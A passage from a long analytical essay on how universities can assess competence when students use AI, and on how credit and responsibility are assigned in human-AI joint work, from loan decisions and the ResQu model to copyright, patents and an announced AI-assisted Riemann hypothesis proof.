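The estimate requires solo ability, since an engineer who can't make one alone may not notice when the AI is wrong. The design requires joint ability, and the explanation requires understanding. A report written at home with unknown help is poor evidence of any of the three.

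Employers don't seem to have lost faith in degrees yet. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) cites government surveys in which the share of employers who called degrees important rose from 18 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2024. But most graduates in work by 2024 had finished studying before ChatGPT appeared, so these figures can't show how much employers would trust a degree earned with ChatGPT's help.

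### What England's regulator found

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, published a study of AI in higher education on 11 November 2026 with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. Between June and September, they gathered the views of over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that 91 of the participants were students or student representatives. The study used round tables, workshops and interviews, which are good for learning how problems arise but not for measuring how common they are.

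Unsupervised work was the main concern. Interviewees described classmates who finished assignments in minutes with AI and got marks similar to those of people who worked unaided, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). Some students told the Office for Students that they felt pressure to use AI, even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it seemed the surest way to a good grade. Grades for assignments that AI can complete therefore mislead employers and disadvantage students who do the work themselves.

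The Office for Students also concluded that detectors don't identify AI use consistently and reliably. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, said they are not reliable enough for disciplinary action (凤凰网, *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story). The best commercial detectors are more reliable than that for essays written mostly by AI, but many university rules are about partial use.

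Those rules are hard to enforce even when no detector is used. Students often don't know what their university allows, and the Office for Students found that staff usually can't tell for certain whether a student followed the policy.

Showing that a student used AI is not enough to show misconduct either. In a 2026 survey cited by the House of Lords Library, 94 percent of British students said they had used AI to help with assessed work, but only 12 percent said they had used AI-generated text directly. The true share who did so may be higher, since students have a reason not to admit it.

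### What the regulator wants

The Office for Students recommends accessible and robust assessment. It says that secure assessment designed to prevent AI use, such as closed-book exams, presentations, performances and practical tests, will often be the most effective. It also supports assignments that let students use AI in realistic ways, as long as they still test the intended skills. EconoTimes reports that Fleming wants "far greater use of AI-free assessment".

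Universities that fail to meet the regulator's requirements could face new conditions on their registration, fines, or suspension of access to student support funding or OfS grants. The legal basis predates the study. Wonkhe's *You can’t hold me to rules you never explained* cites condition B4 of the registration rules, which requires universities to design assessments to minimise opportunities for misconduct. According to 凤凰网, a revised quality regime will also require universities to show that their assessments can withstand AI. The OfS plans more research. Fleming and his co-author from Advance HE warn that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation.

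McVitty finds the study's conclusions fairly obvious and thinks universities need more help with how to change than with what to change. Many are trying to redesign assessment with little money and divided staff. Universities UK, which represents universities, replied that many have already made major changes and that different subjects need different methods. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies continuing to certify skills through assignments that an AI can pass alone.

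### Four assessment policies

An assessment is secure if the institution controls the conditions well enough to know who did the work and with what help. Secure assessment is often free of AI, but it doesn't have to be. A student who works with a specified AI in a supervised room is also taking a secure assessment. Institutions can choose between four broad policies:

| Policy | What it can certify | Main weakness |
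|---|---|---|
| AI-free secure assessment throughout | Solo ability in every module | Leaves out long projects and work with AI |
| Secure assessment at key points | Solo ability in the core skills | Can miss gaps between the checks |
| Open assessment that expects AI use | Joint ability, if the AI can't pass alone | The student may have added nothing |
| Separate certification of solo and joint ability | Both, for the skills tested | Needs two sets of tests |

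The best argument for **AI-free assessment throughout** is that every mark is then evidence of what the student can do. Students also have a reason to learn in every module, and nobody has to enforce rules about what students do at home. The policy suits professional bodies that already rely mainly on exams for evidence of knowledge. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international accountancy body, introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2025, it announced that it would end them from March 2026 except in special circumstances, because methods of cheating were developing faster than its safeguards. ACCA loses convenience by moving its exams back to test centres, but a university that replaced every essay and project with an exam would lose entire forms of assessment, which is a much greater loss.

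**Secure assessment at key points** provides most of the confidence of securing every module, with far fewer tests. Suppose 300 students each take 18 modules. Securing every module requires 5,400 supervised sittings, while four checks per student require 1,200. If students' marks on any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four tests has a reliability of 0.80 and the average of 18 has a reliability of 0.95, by the formula used earlier for oral exams. Four tests are therefore enough for a reasonable estimate of general competence. They can't show that a student knows the content of the other 14 modules, so a nursing school should test drug calculations directly in one of its checks. The first check should come early, before students have spent two years relying on AI for the basics.

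Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), leaves this choice to universities. Its 2025 guidance describes reform across a whole programme, secure assessment in every subject, and a combination of the two.

**Open assessment that expects AI use** is closest to the way many graduates will work. Most of the students who spoke to the Office for Students felt strongly that they would need AI skills after university. An open assignment can also be much more ambitious, since a student with a coding agent can build what once took a team. But before using the assignment to award credit, the examiner should give the task statement to a leading AI and have a colleague mark the answer without knowing who produced it. If the AI's answer passes, a student's pass doesn't show that they can do more than copy the task into a chatbot. The examiner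 has to repeat this check whenever a better model appears, as Anthropic found when Claude kept beating its hiring test.

Some universities combine open and secure assessment. The University of Bath has a "two lane model", in which staff must either hold an assessment in a closed, AI-free environment or design it on the assumption that students will use AI. The University of Sydney has had a similar policy since 2025, under which teachers generally can't ban AI in unsupervised work. Both policies remove take-home essays that prohibit AI, which reward students for breaking the rule. They also remove the need for a "traffic light" scheme, which labels each assignment by how much AI it permits. Based on interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities, Wonkhe (2026) reports a shift from such schemes to open and closed assessment.

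Two lanes can still produce a misleading degree if the university averages them into one grade. With **separate certification**, a graduate's transcript might instead read:

- Structural design, unaided, supervised: 58
- Structural design with AI, supervised, with the model and date: 74

An employer whose engineers always work with AI could give more weight to the student's score of 74 with AI, and one whose engineers must check an AI's calculations could look at the score of 58 without it. The university would have to supervise the AI-assisted test too, or the student could get help from another person or a better model. It should also publish the score the AI got alone, so that employers can tell whether the student added anything.

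For most degrees, combining secure checks at key points with open coursework seems the best use of limited staff time. Separate marks for work with and without AI would make the result much more useful to employers, and staff could produce them by adding one or two supervised tests with AI to the same secure checks. The case for securing every module is stronger in programmes that license people for dangerous work, because a graduate who lacks one skill could injure someone.

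### Whether exam halls test the wrong skills

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called returning to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do in response to AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), she thinks it would test students' skills poorly. Graduates seldom have to write from memory for three hours. Even a perfectly secure exam can lack validity if it rewards fast recall when the degree is supposed to certify careful research.

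Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, agrees that bringing back traditional exams everywhere would be a mistake, but denies that the regulator asked for this. The OfS study used the word "traditional" only once, in describing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which includes practical options as well as closed-book exams. Under secure conditions, a student nurse can show how to dress a wound, and a programmer can find a fault in unfamiliar code on a locked-down computer with the documentation available. Coate's objection is therefore strong against relying only on closed-book exams, but much weaker against secure assessment in general.

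The objection remains strong for work that takes weeks, such as finding sources and building a long argument from them. Schools have the same problem. Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, wrote on 18 November that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, is entirely the student's own (*Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, 2026). It will soon propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and three English A-levels, which students usually take at 18. Replacing the coursework with an exam would make it clearer who wrote the answers but would remove most of the evidence that students can carry out a long investigation.

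A university could keep the long project and add a supervised exercise. Students might spend six weeks on their research, then sit the exercise, in which they receive a new source and write two pages on how it affects their conclusions. Someone who had an AI do the research would find this difficult unless they had studied the result closely. The two pages show whether the student can reason about the subject, though they don't prove who wrote the project. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that even before AI, students could submit coursework without understanding it.

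### Combining coursework with a supervised test

An examiner who has several pieces of evidence can combine them using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the student is competent / chance of it if not)

Suppose 70 percent of students in a programme are competent by the end. With AI available, 95 percent of the competent students and 90 percent of the others hand in good coursework, as in the first section's example. In a supervised test, 90 percent of the competent students and 20 percent of the others pass. For a student with good coursework, the calculation is:

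| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Chance that the student is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 / 0.30 | 2.33 | 70% |
| Good coursework | 2.33 × (0.95 / 0.90) | 2.46 | 71% |
| Good coursework and a passed test | 2.46 × (0.90 / 0.20) | 11.1 | 92% |
| Good coursework and a failed test | 2.46 × (0.10 / 0.80) | 0.31 | 24% |

The coursework moves the examiner's estimate by one percentage point. The test then raises it by about 20 points if the student passes or lowers it by nearly 50 if they fail. With the example's figures from before AI, the coursework alone would have raised the estimate to 95 percent.

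A student who fails the test and then passes a second one has a 58 percent chance of being competent, which is too uncertain for most credentials. A student who passes both has a 98 percent chance. These figures assume that the tests make independent errors. A competent person who panics in exam halls may do badly on two written exams, so a practical test or a conversation would usually be a better second check. Item response theory can give a more precise estimate of competence when the results come from many questions of different difficulty.

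Universities usually take a weighted average of marks instead, which can give uninformative coursework a great deal of influence. Suppose coursework counts for 60 percent of a module, the exam counts for 40 percent and the pass mark is 40. An AI-written essay that scores 70 contributes 0.6 × 70 = 42 marks, so the student passes the module even with zero in the exam. Lowering the coursework's weight to 50 percent barely helps, because the student still needs only 10 out of 100 in the exam. If the credential promises solo ability, the university should require a pass in the supervised part as well as a sufficient average.

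### Smart glasses

A supervised test is informative only if the supervision works. Smart glasses with a camera, a small display and a connection to an AI could let a candidate read answers while appearing to look at the paper. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports an assessment expert's warning that wearable AI has dealt a "death blow" to exams as we know them. The expert described a case in New Zealand as a small part of a larger problem and doubted that banning the devices would solve it.

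In the example above, 20 percent of students who aren't competent pass the supervised test honestly. If 5 percent of these students wore smart glasses and always passed, the group's pass rate would rise to 24 percent. A student with good coursework who passed would then have a 90 percent chance of being competent, instead of 92 percent. If half of the students who aren't competent wore the glasses, their pass rate would rise to 60 percent and that chance would drop to 79 percent. The exam therefore remains useful when there is a little undetected cheating, but widespread cheating would make it nearly as uninformative as the coursework.

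Ofqual expects exam boards to have relevant staff trained to spot wearable devices by the summer 2027 exams. It gave the boards until 30 November 2026 to explain what else they were doing, and acknowledged that the boards cannot rely on invigilators alone. Invigilators can inspect glasses before an exam, but they can't ban them all, since many candidates need them. Blocking internet access would stop devices that depend on it, but not devices that can run a model themselves.

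Changing the test could do more to prevent cheating with smart glasses than inspecting every candidate. A practical task makes candidates use their hands, and an examiner in a live conversation can notice pauses or eye movements that suggest reading, although nerves can cause both. Cheating is still much easier in unsupervised work than in these supervised assessments, so the threat from smart glasses is a good reason for institutions to use several kinds of secure assessment rather than return to take-home essays.

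### Why suspicion should lead to another test

Deciding whether a student is competent is different from deciding whether they broke a rule. British universities usually decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so they must show that the student more likely than not committed the offence. A detector flag can seem to meet this standard by itself. The detector in the earlier example catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. If 5 percent of essays are AI-written, an essay it flags has a 70 percent chance of being AI-written. If a university penalised every flagged student, three in ten of those students would be innocent.

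The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the same difficulty in 1977. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid, any one spectator probably sneaked in. Yet it seems wrong to make one of them pay on that evidence alone, since it applies equally to everyone there. A detector's flag is about a particular essay, so it is better evidence than the rodeo's numbers. But a student with a plain style may be flagged without having cheated, and can't easily disprove a statistical score. Evidence of what the student did is much fairer, such as a revision history that shows a large paste from a chatbot, or a hidden device found by an invigilator.

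How confident a university should be also depends on the harm of each mistake. Penalising a student does less expected harm than letting them off only if:

chance of guilt > harm of a wrong penalty / (harm of a wrong penalty + harm of a missed offence)

If wrongly penalising someone is nine times as harmful as missing an offence, the chance of guilt must exceed 90 percent before a penalty is justified. A student who is wrongly penalised can lose their degree, or their visa if they came from abroad. Missing one offence does much less harm if the university has another way to check whether the student is competent.

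A university can use an extra supervised test to check whether a student has the ability the degree promises, without settling who wrote the essay. If the university tests an honest student by mistake, the student loses perhaps an hour and feels some anxiety. Passing is good evidence of the ability. If the student fails, the university can withhold the credit until they pass, as it would for anyone else who had not yet shown the skill. The university must have a rule allowing such tests before the assignment starts, or students will reasonably see the test as a punishment.

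Failing the test shouldn't count as proof of misconduct. Suppose the extra test is a short oral exam with the same failure rates as in the earlier example of students explaining their code. Failing it would raise the flagged student's chance of guilt from 70 to 81 percent, still below the 90 percent standard. Passing wouldn't prove innocence either. Whether the student passes or fails, the university still needs evidence of what they did before penalising them.

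Student complaints provide little information about how often universities get this wrong. The OIA, the independent body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, reports in its *Casework note* that it has received few complaints about AI use so far, almost all from students who had been through a misconduct procedure. Wrongly accused students may not complain, particularly if the penalty is small or they don't expect to win. Advance HE's summary of the 2026 student survey notes that some students worry about false accusations, although this worry is becoming less common.

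Extra tests can also be unfair if the university gives them only to students flagged by a detector. A student who naturally writes like an AI could be tested every term, while one who disguises AI text well would never be tested. The university can reduce this problem by also testing students chosen at random, which also shows how many unflagged students can't do the work. If that number is high, the university should give everyone a supervised test.

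## Deciding who answers for joint work

A graduate who passes every supervised test may still spend a career signing work that an AI mostly produced. Suppose a bank has an AI recommend whether to grant each loan, and a loan officer reviews the recommendation and signs the decision. If the bank wrongly refuses someone, the officer may have to answer for it despite having had almost no effect on the result.

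Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the extent to which the person's actions shaped the outcome. Courts and colleagues often consider causal responsibility when they decide on liability or blame, but a person can have a great deal of one kind and very little of the other.

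### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure causal responsibility by how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's part is known. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes in bits. If Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine contributed, then:

human responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

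The result is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of that output. The rest of the uncertainty, which the output accounts for, is the mutual information between the output and the decision.

Suppose the AI recommends granting half of the loans, and the officer follows 95 percent of its recommendations, whether they are to grant or to refuse. The final decisions are then also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, one decision has a 95 percent chance and the other 5 percent:

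H(Z given Y) = −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The officer's causal responsibility is therefore 29 percent. It changes quickly as the officer agrees with the AI more often:

| Recommendations followed | Officer's causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The score also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the AI refuses only 10 percent of applicants and the officer still overrules 5 percent of recommendations of each kind, the officer's score rises from 29 to 49 percent. The decisions vary less in this case, so the same rate of overruling accounts for more of the variation.

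The formula credits the officer only with what can't be predicted from the AI's output. An officer who studies every file and independently reaches the AI's answer each time scores zero. Measuring the difference the officer makes compared with the AI alone would also give zero, whereas the Shapley value would give the officer half of whatever both could have supplied.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets, with an operator who decides whether to fire. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the weapon is. If the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, the operator's share fell below 20 percent, and at three times as good it was close to zero. The share was the same whether the weapon waited for the operator's approval or fired unless the operator stopped it. But the model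 leaves out time, and in practice these arrangements could differ a lot because an operator may not react in time.

They conclude that policies requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because the person may not affect anything. This follows from the model, though an operator with little average influence might still prevent one disaster.

### Why influence is not good judgement

A person can score highly by making bad decisions. Suppose the loan AI is right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are evenly split between grants and refusals. Five officers could use it like this:

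| What the officer does | Causal responsibility | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Overrules only the AI's mistakes | 29% | 100% |
| Overrules a random 5 percent of recommendations | 29% | 90.5% |
| Signs everything | 0% | 95% |
| Ignores the AI and tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0% | 5% |

The officer who corrects every mistake has the same score as the one who overrules at random. The officer who reverses every recommendation changes every result but has a score of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision. The score measures how independent a person's decisions are from the machine, so a bank should use it only alongside a measure of how often those decisions are right. Otherwise, the bank could make its officers look more involved by having them decide at random.

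### What people contributed and what they felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. For each item, they saw a red or green light from a classification system and a rectangle whose length gave a clue to whether the item was defective. They then accepted or rejected the item. They made 100 decisions with each of two systems, and the first 50 with each were mainly for practice. The paper's expanded version of the formula contains a misprint. It subtracts the entropy of the person's choices when it should subtract the entropy of the machine's output.

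The weaker system classified 69 percent of items correctly and the stronger one 87 percent. The researchers varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that half of the students were about as accurate as the weaker system and the other half about as accurate as the stronger one. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
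|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order correctly, and most of its values were fairly close. It was far off for the less accurate students with the stronger system, who should have followed the light nearly every time but relied on their own eyes much more than that. Their combined performance was equivalent to getting about 84 percent right. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light, so their high measured responsibility reflected poor judgement. Some clinicians in the earlier medical studies made the same mistake when they kept wrong diagnoses against a more accurate AI.

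How responsible the students felt followed the measured pattern quite well, but a further analysis found that it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. An organisation that asks its staff how responsible they feel may therefore learn mainly what they think of the software.

The students also rated whether another person using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. Their average answers ranged from 4.3 to 5.9, higher than their ratings of their own contribution. This may show that they think a person can be responsible for a decision while contributing little to it. It doesn't show that people judge others more harshly than themselves, because the two questions differed.

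### Judging a single event

An average over many decisions is of limited use for investigating one bad decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for a single event: how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable the person's action was given all the information they had.

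Their worked example could describe a bank clerk who checks payments, a fifth of which are fraudulent. The system flags one payment, and on that evidence alone the chance of fraud is 72 percent. What the clerk knows about the customer would by itself put the chance at 1 percent. A person who combined the two correctly would arrive at 8 percent.

The clerk's share of the information depends on whether this combined estimate is closer to the clerk's or to the system's:

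clerk's share = distance from the system's estimate / (distance from the system's estimate + distance from the clerk's estimate)

The distance here is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The combined estimate of 8 percent is much closer to 1 percent than to 72 percent, so the clerk's share is 79 percent.

To judge the action, Douer and Meyer assign a value to each result. Catching a fraud or passing an honest payment is worth 10, blocking an honest payment is worth −10, and missing a fraud is worth −20. Passing the payment has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and blocking it has an expected value of −8.4. They measure reasonableness as e raised to the difference between the chosen action's expected value and the best action's. Passing the payment was the best action, so it scores e⁰ = 1, or fully reasonable.

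In the example, the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The clerk supplied most of the information and cost the bank money, but doesn't deserve blame, because the same decision would be right 92 times out of 100.

The reasonableness score is less useful when the person didn't choose the best action, because it then depends on the units. Blocking the payment scores e⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero. If the bank recorded the values in units ten times larger, the difference would be 1.6 instead of 16, and blocking would score e⁻¹·⁶, or 20 percent. An investigator also has to reconstruct what the clerk knew at the time, which may be the hardest part.

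In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival rule that starts from whether the person's act was pivotal, meaning that a different act would have changed the outcome. The rule sets responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the person's act pivotal. Suppose a payment needs approval from at least two of three checkers, and the AI, the clerk and a manager all approve it. The clerk's decision would have mattered only if one of the others had refused, so N is 1 and the clerk's responsibility is 1/2. If the manager had refused, the clerk's approval would have been pivotal, so N would be 0 and the clerk's responsibility would be 1.

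A loan officer who can overrule the AI is pivotal in every decision and so, by this rule, fully responsible for each one. This is true even if the officer follows every recommendation and therefore scores zero on the ResQu model. Douer and Meyer reject using the rule to design systems because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, while a designer needs an average over future events. They add that people and machines seldom act as simple substitutes for each other.

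The objection about known actions matters little after an accident, when the actions and the outcome are usually known. Pivotality then shows whether the person could have prevented the harm. It doesn't show whether they had any reason to, so an investigator should also judge how reasonable the act was.

### Should blame follow influence?

One position is that people should take blame only in proportion to their actual influence. Douer and Meyer warn that otherwise a person who contributed very little may face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves.

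Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. The alert is right 99.975 percent of the time, and operators estimate that their own judgment is right 90 percent of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator thinks the tank is full despite an alert, there is a 99.8 percent chance that it is empty, so by these figures the operator should always obey the alert and has zero causal responsibility.

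The researchers then told five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The other four, the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker, held the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In another case, the operator delayed production by 15 minutes by checking an alert that turned out to be right. Three of the five held the operator responsible for the delay. The researchers acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal, but they show how an operator could be blamed either for trusting a machine or for doubting it.

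The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for a failure and protect the company that built or bought the system.

The dairy's managers had a point, however. In the first case the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank lasts about four hours. An operator who knew that would have had much better evidence than the usual 90 percent guess. The supervisor argued that the operator could have called to ask. A call would have taken almost no effort, but the calculation allowed only flushing the tank or going to inspect it. A responsibility of zero therefore depends on which choices and information the analyst includes.

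The opposite position is that whoever signs the work must answer for all of it, whatever their share. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes this position on mathematical research, holding that human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of results when they use automated techniques.

Holding people responsible for a decision even when they had little influence on it gives them a reason to check the AI's work. If blame shrank with influence, a loan officer who read the files and sometimes overruled the AI would bear more blame than one who signed everything unread, who would bear none. An applicant also needs one identifiable person who can explain and correct the decision, which a contribution score of 8 percent doesn't provide.

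But the person who signs off on work isn't always able to check it. If the bank sends an officer 240 files in an eight-hour day, the officer has two minutes for each. Holding the officer fully responsible for the AI's mistakes would let the bank escape the consequences of its own staffing decision.

The most defensible rule is to assign responsibility for the work before it starts, and to give whoever accepts that responsibility enough time, information and authority to carry it out. A person who has all three but doesn't check the work should be fully responsible for it, however little they influenced it. If the organisation didn't provide them, it should answer for the mistakes that nobody in that position could have caught.

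Measures of causal responsibility are useful for checking whether such a role is real, but a low score can mean either that the AI is very good or that the officer has stopped reading. A bank could find out which by mixing 40 deliberately wrong recommendations into a month's files and holding back the resulting decisions so that no applicant suffers. Suppose one officer catches 34 and another catches 3. Both may follow 99 percent of the ordinary recommendations and score 8 percent for causal responsibility, but only the first is checking them. If nearly every officer catches only a few, the workload or the software is probably at fault.

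### Copyright and patents

People who share the blame for joint work with an AI may also want credit for it. Under American copyright and patent law, credit depends on the kind of contribution the person made, and there is no minimum percentage.

In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over an AI's output to make them its author. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the AI determines how to express them. The report includes an image that an AI made from a long prompt about a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, and the image included a human hand that wasn't in the prompt.

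Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this conclusion, and neither does choosing the best of several outputs. A person can still hold copyright in:

- their own writing or drawing, if it remains perceptible in the output
- creative changes they make to the output
- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made material, such as the layout of a comic.

The student in the invented log typed 120 of the essay's 500 words. The student would have copyright in those words, if they were original enough, and perhaps in the essay's arrangement. Nobody would have copyright in the other 380 words as the AI wrote them. The student also asked for the objection about deliveries, which improved the argument, but that request was an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. Copyright therefore follows the share of words more closely than the share of decisions, so it is a poor guide to who did the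 thinking.

Patent law comes closer to a test of who did the thinking. An inventor is someone who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and doesn't allow applicants to name it as an inventor. This replaced guidance from February 2024, which had borrowed a test that courts use for joint inventors and required the person's contribution to be significant compared with the whole invention. The Office now uses that test only for inventions by several people. One person who worked with an AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention.

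Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the AI names one that works. The chemist chose the goal, but the complete idea of the molecule first appeared in the AI's output. It is hard to say whether the chemist conceived the molecule by reading and recognising it there, and calling the AI a tool doesn't answer that question. If the AI's molecule didn't work until the chemist changed it, dated notes could show what the chemist had in mind and when.

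### Authors of research

Most journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't answer for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. People who used AI must disclose how they used it.

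These rules require an author to have both causal responsibility, by contributing to the work, and role responsibility, by answering for the result. That works well when people do the research. If an AI does nearly all of it, a paper may have someone willing to answer for it but nobody who contributed enough to be its author.

Mathematicians now face this problem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that language models can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. The *Leiden Declaration*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, responds by reserving credit as well as responsibility for humans. It also asks authors to disclose their tools and to try to find and credit the earlier work behind a result.

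Critics doubt that this would preserve credit for people. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that mathematicians cite the proofs they rely on, but not usually the older proofs behind those. As AI-written proofs multiply, profbachman expects human work to move further back in the chain and stop being cited, and sees nothing in the declaration's recommendations that would prevent this.

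Other mathematicians would change what counts as credit:

- Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.
- Etingof and Gerovitch would move away from an "ownership culture" and judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and oral examination.
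- Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), by the Oxford mathematician András Juhász, argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

Guo's rule in effect subtracts what an AI could have done alone from a person's credit. Because AI can do more alone with each new model, an evaluator would have to use the tools that existed when the person did the work. The rule also can't show who understands a result, which matters more to Etingof and Gerovitch because they want universities to hire people for their understanding and judgement.

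Disclosure is easier to agree on. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed disclosure statements, and it opens with one. Kretschmer names the model, lists its tasks, which included finding examples, searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human did all of the writing. This is much more informative than "the author used AI", but it is still the author's own account, and a reader couldn't check it without a log.

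### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the proof is valid.

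The main public evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he set himself and Claude to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and guided them to the right setting for trying the same thing on the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says there were tens of such moments and gives one example, Claude's suggestion about how many times to repeat a certain construction, which he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The note also includes a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

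By this account, Alpöge supplied the direction and much of the argument came from Claude. Under Guo's rule, he might deserve a lot of credit for a decisive early choice, even if he wrote almost none of the 17 million lines. But the account comes from one participant's memory, and people are often wrong about whether an idea came from them or from an AI. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, so giving Claude generous credit doesn't go against his own interest.

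The proof also divides people who would otherwise agree about human responsibility. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for the document or even to understand it. Under the Leiden Declaration, a human author is still responsible for the document's correctness.

Separating the duties resolves part of this conflict. The checking programs have established that the steps are valid, so nobody has to vouch for 17 million lines. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. The Leiden Declaration identifies this translation between computer code and human mathematics as a point where errors can enter. Alpöge could answer for the translation in full. The association's objection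 is much stronger when it comes to explaining why the hypothesis is true. Williams reports that the proof's length and rough state still make it impossible to say what new ideas it offers.

To say with confidence who contributed what, a historian or a prize committee would need a much fuller record than the note:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Who thought of combining the two ideas? | Alpöge's dated notes from before the work began, and the complete prompt transcripts |
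| Who made each later suggestion? | The same transcripts, including the attempts that failed |
| What did Alpöge reject or redirect? | Saved versions of the argument, each linked to the request that changed it |
| What came from earlier work? | Citations, and a list of the papers that Claude and Alpöge consulted |
| What would Claude have done alone? | New runs of the same model without Alpöge's guidance |
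| Who answers for the theorem's statement? | A signed declaration by the person who checked it |

Transcripts could show who first wrote an idea down, but not how much difference it made. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give the same version of Claude the problem several times with Alpöge's opening idea and several times without it. If Claude found a proof in one of ten runs without the idea and in seven of ten with it, the idea would have raised the chance of success by 60 percentage points.

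Repeating the whole effort twenty times might be very expensive. A cheaper test would restart Claude from saved points in the original work, just before each of Alpöge's interventions, and let it continue alone. This is possible only if Anthropic kept the exact model and everything Claude could see at those points. Later models can't replace it, because they may have learned the published proof. Claude would also have to run without web access, or it could look up the proof.

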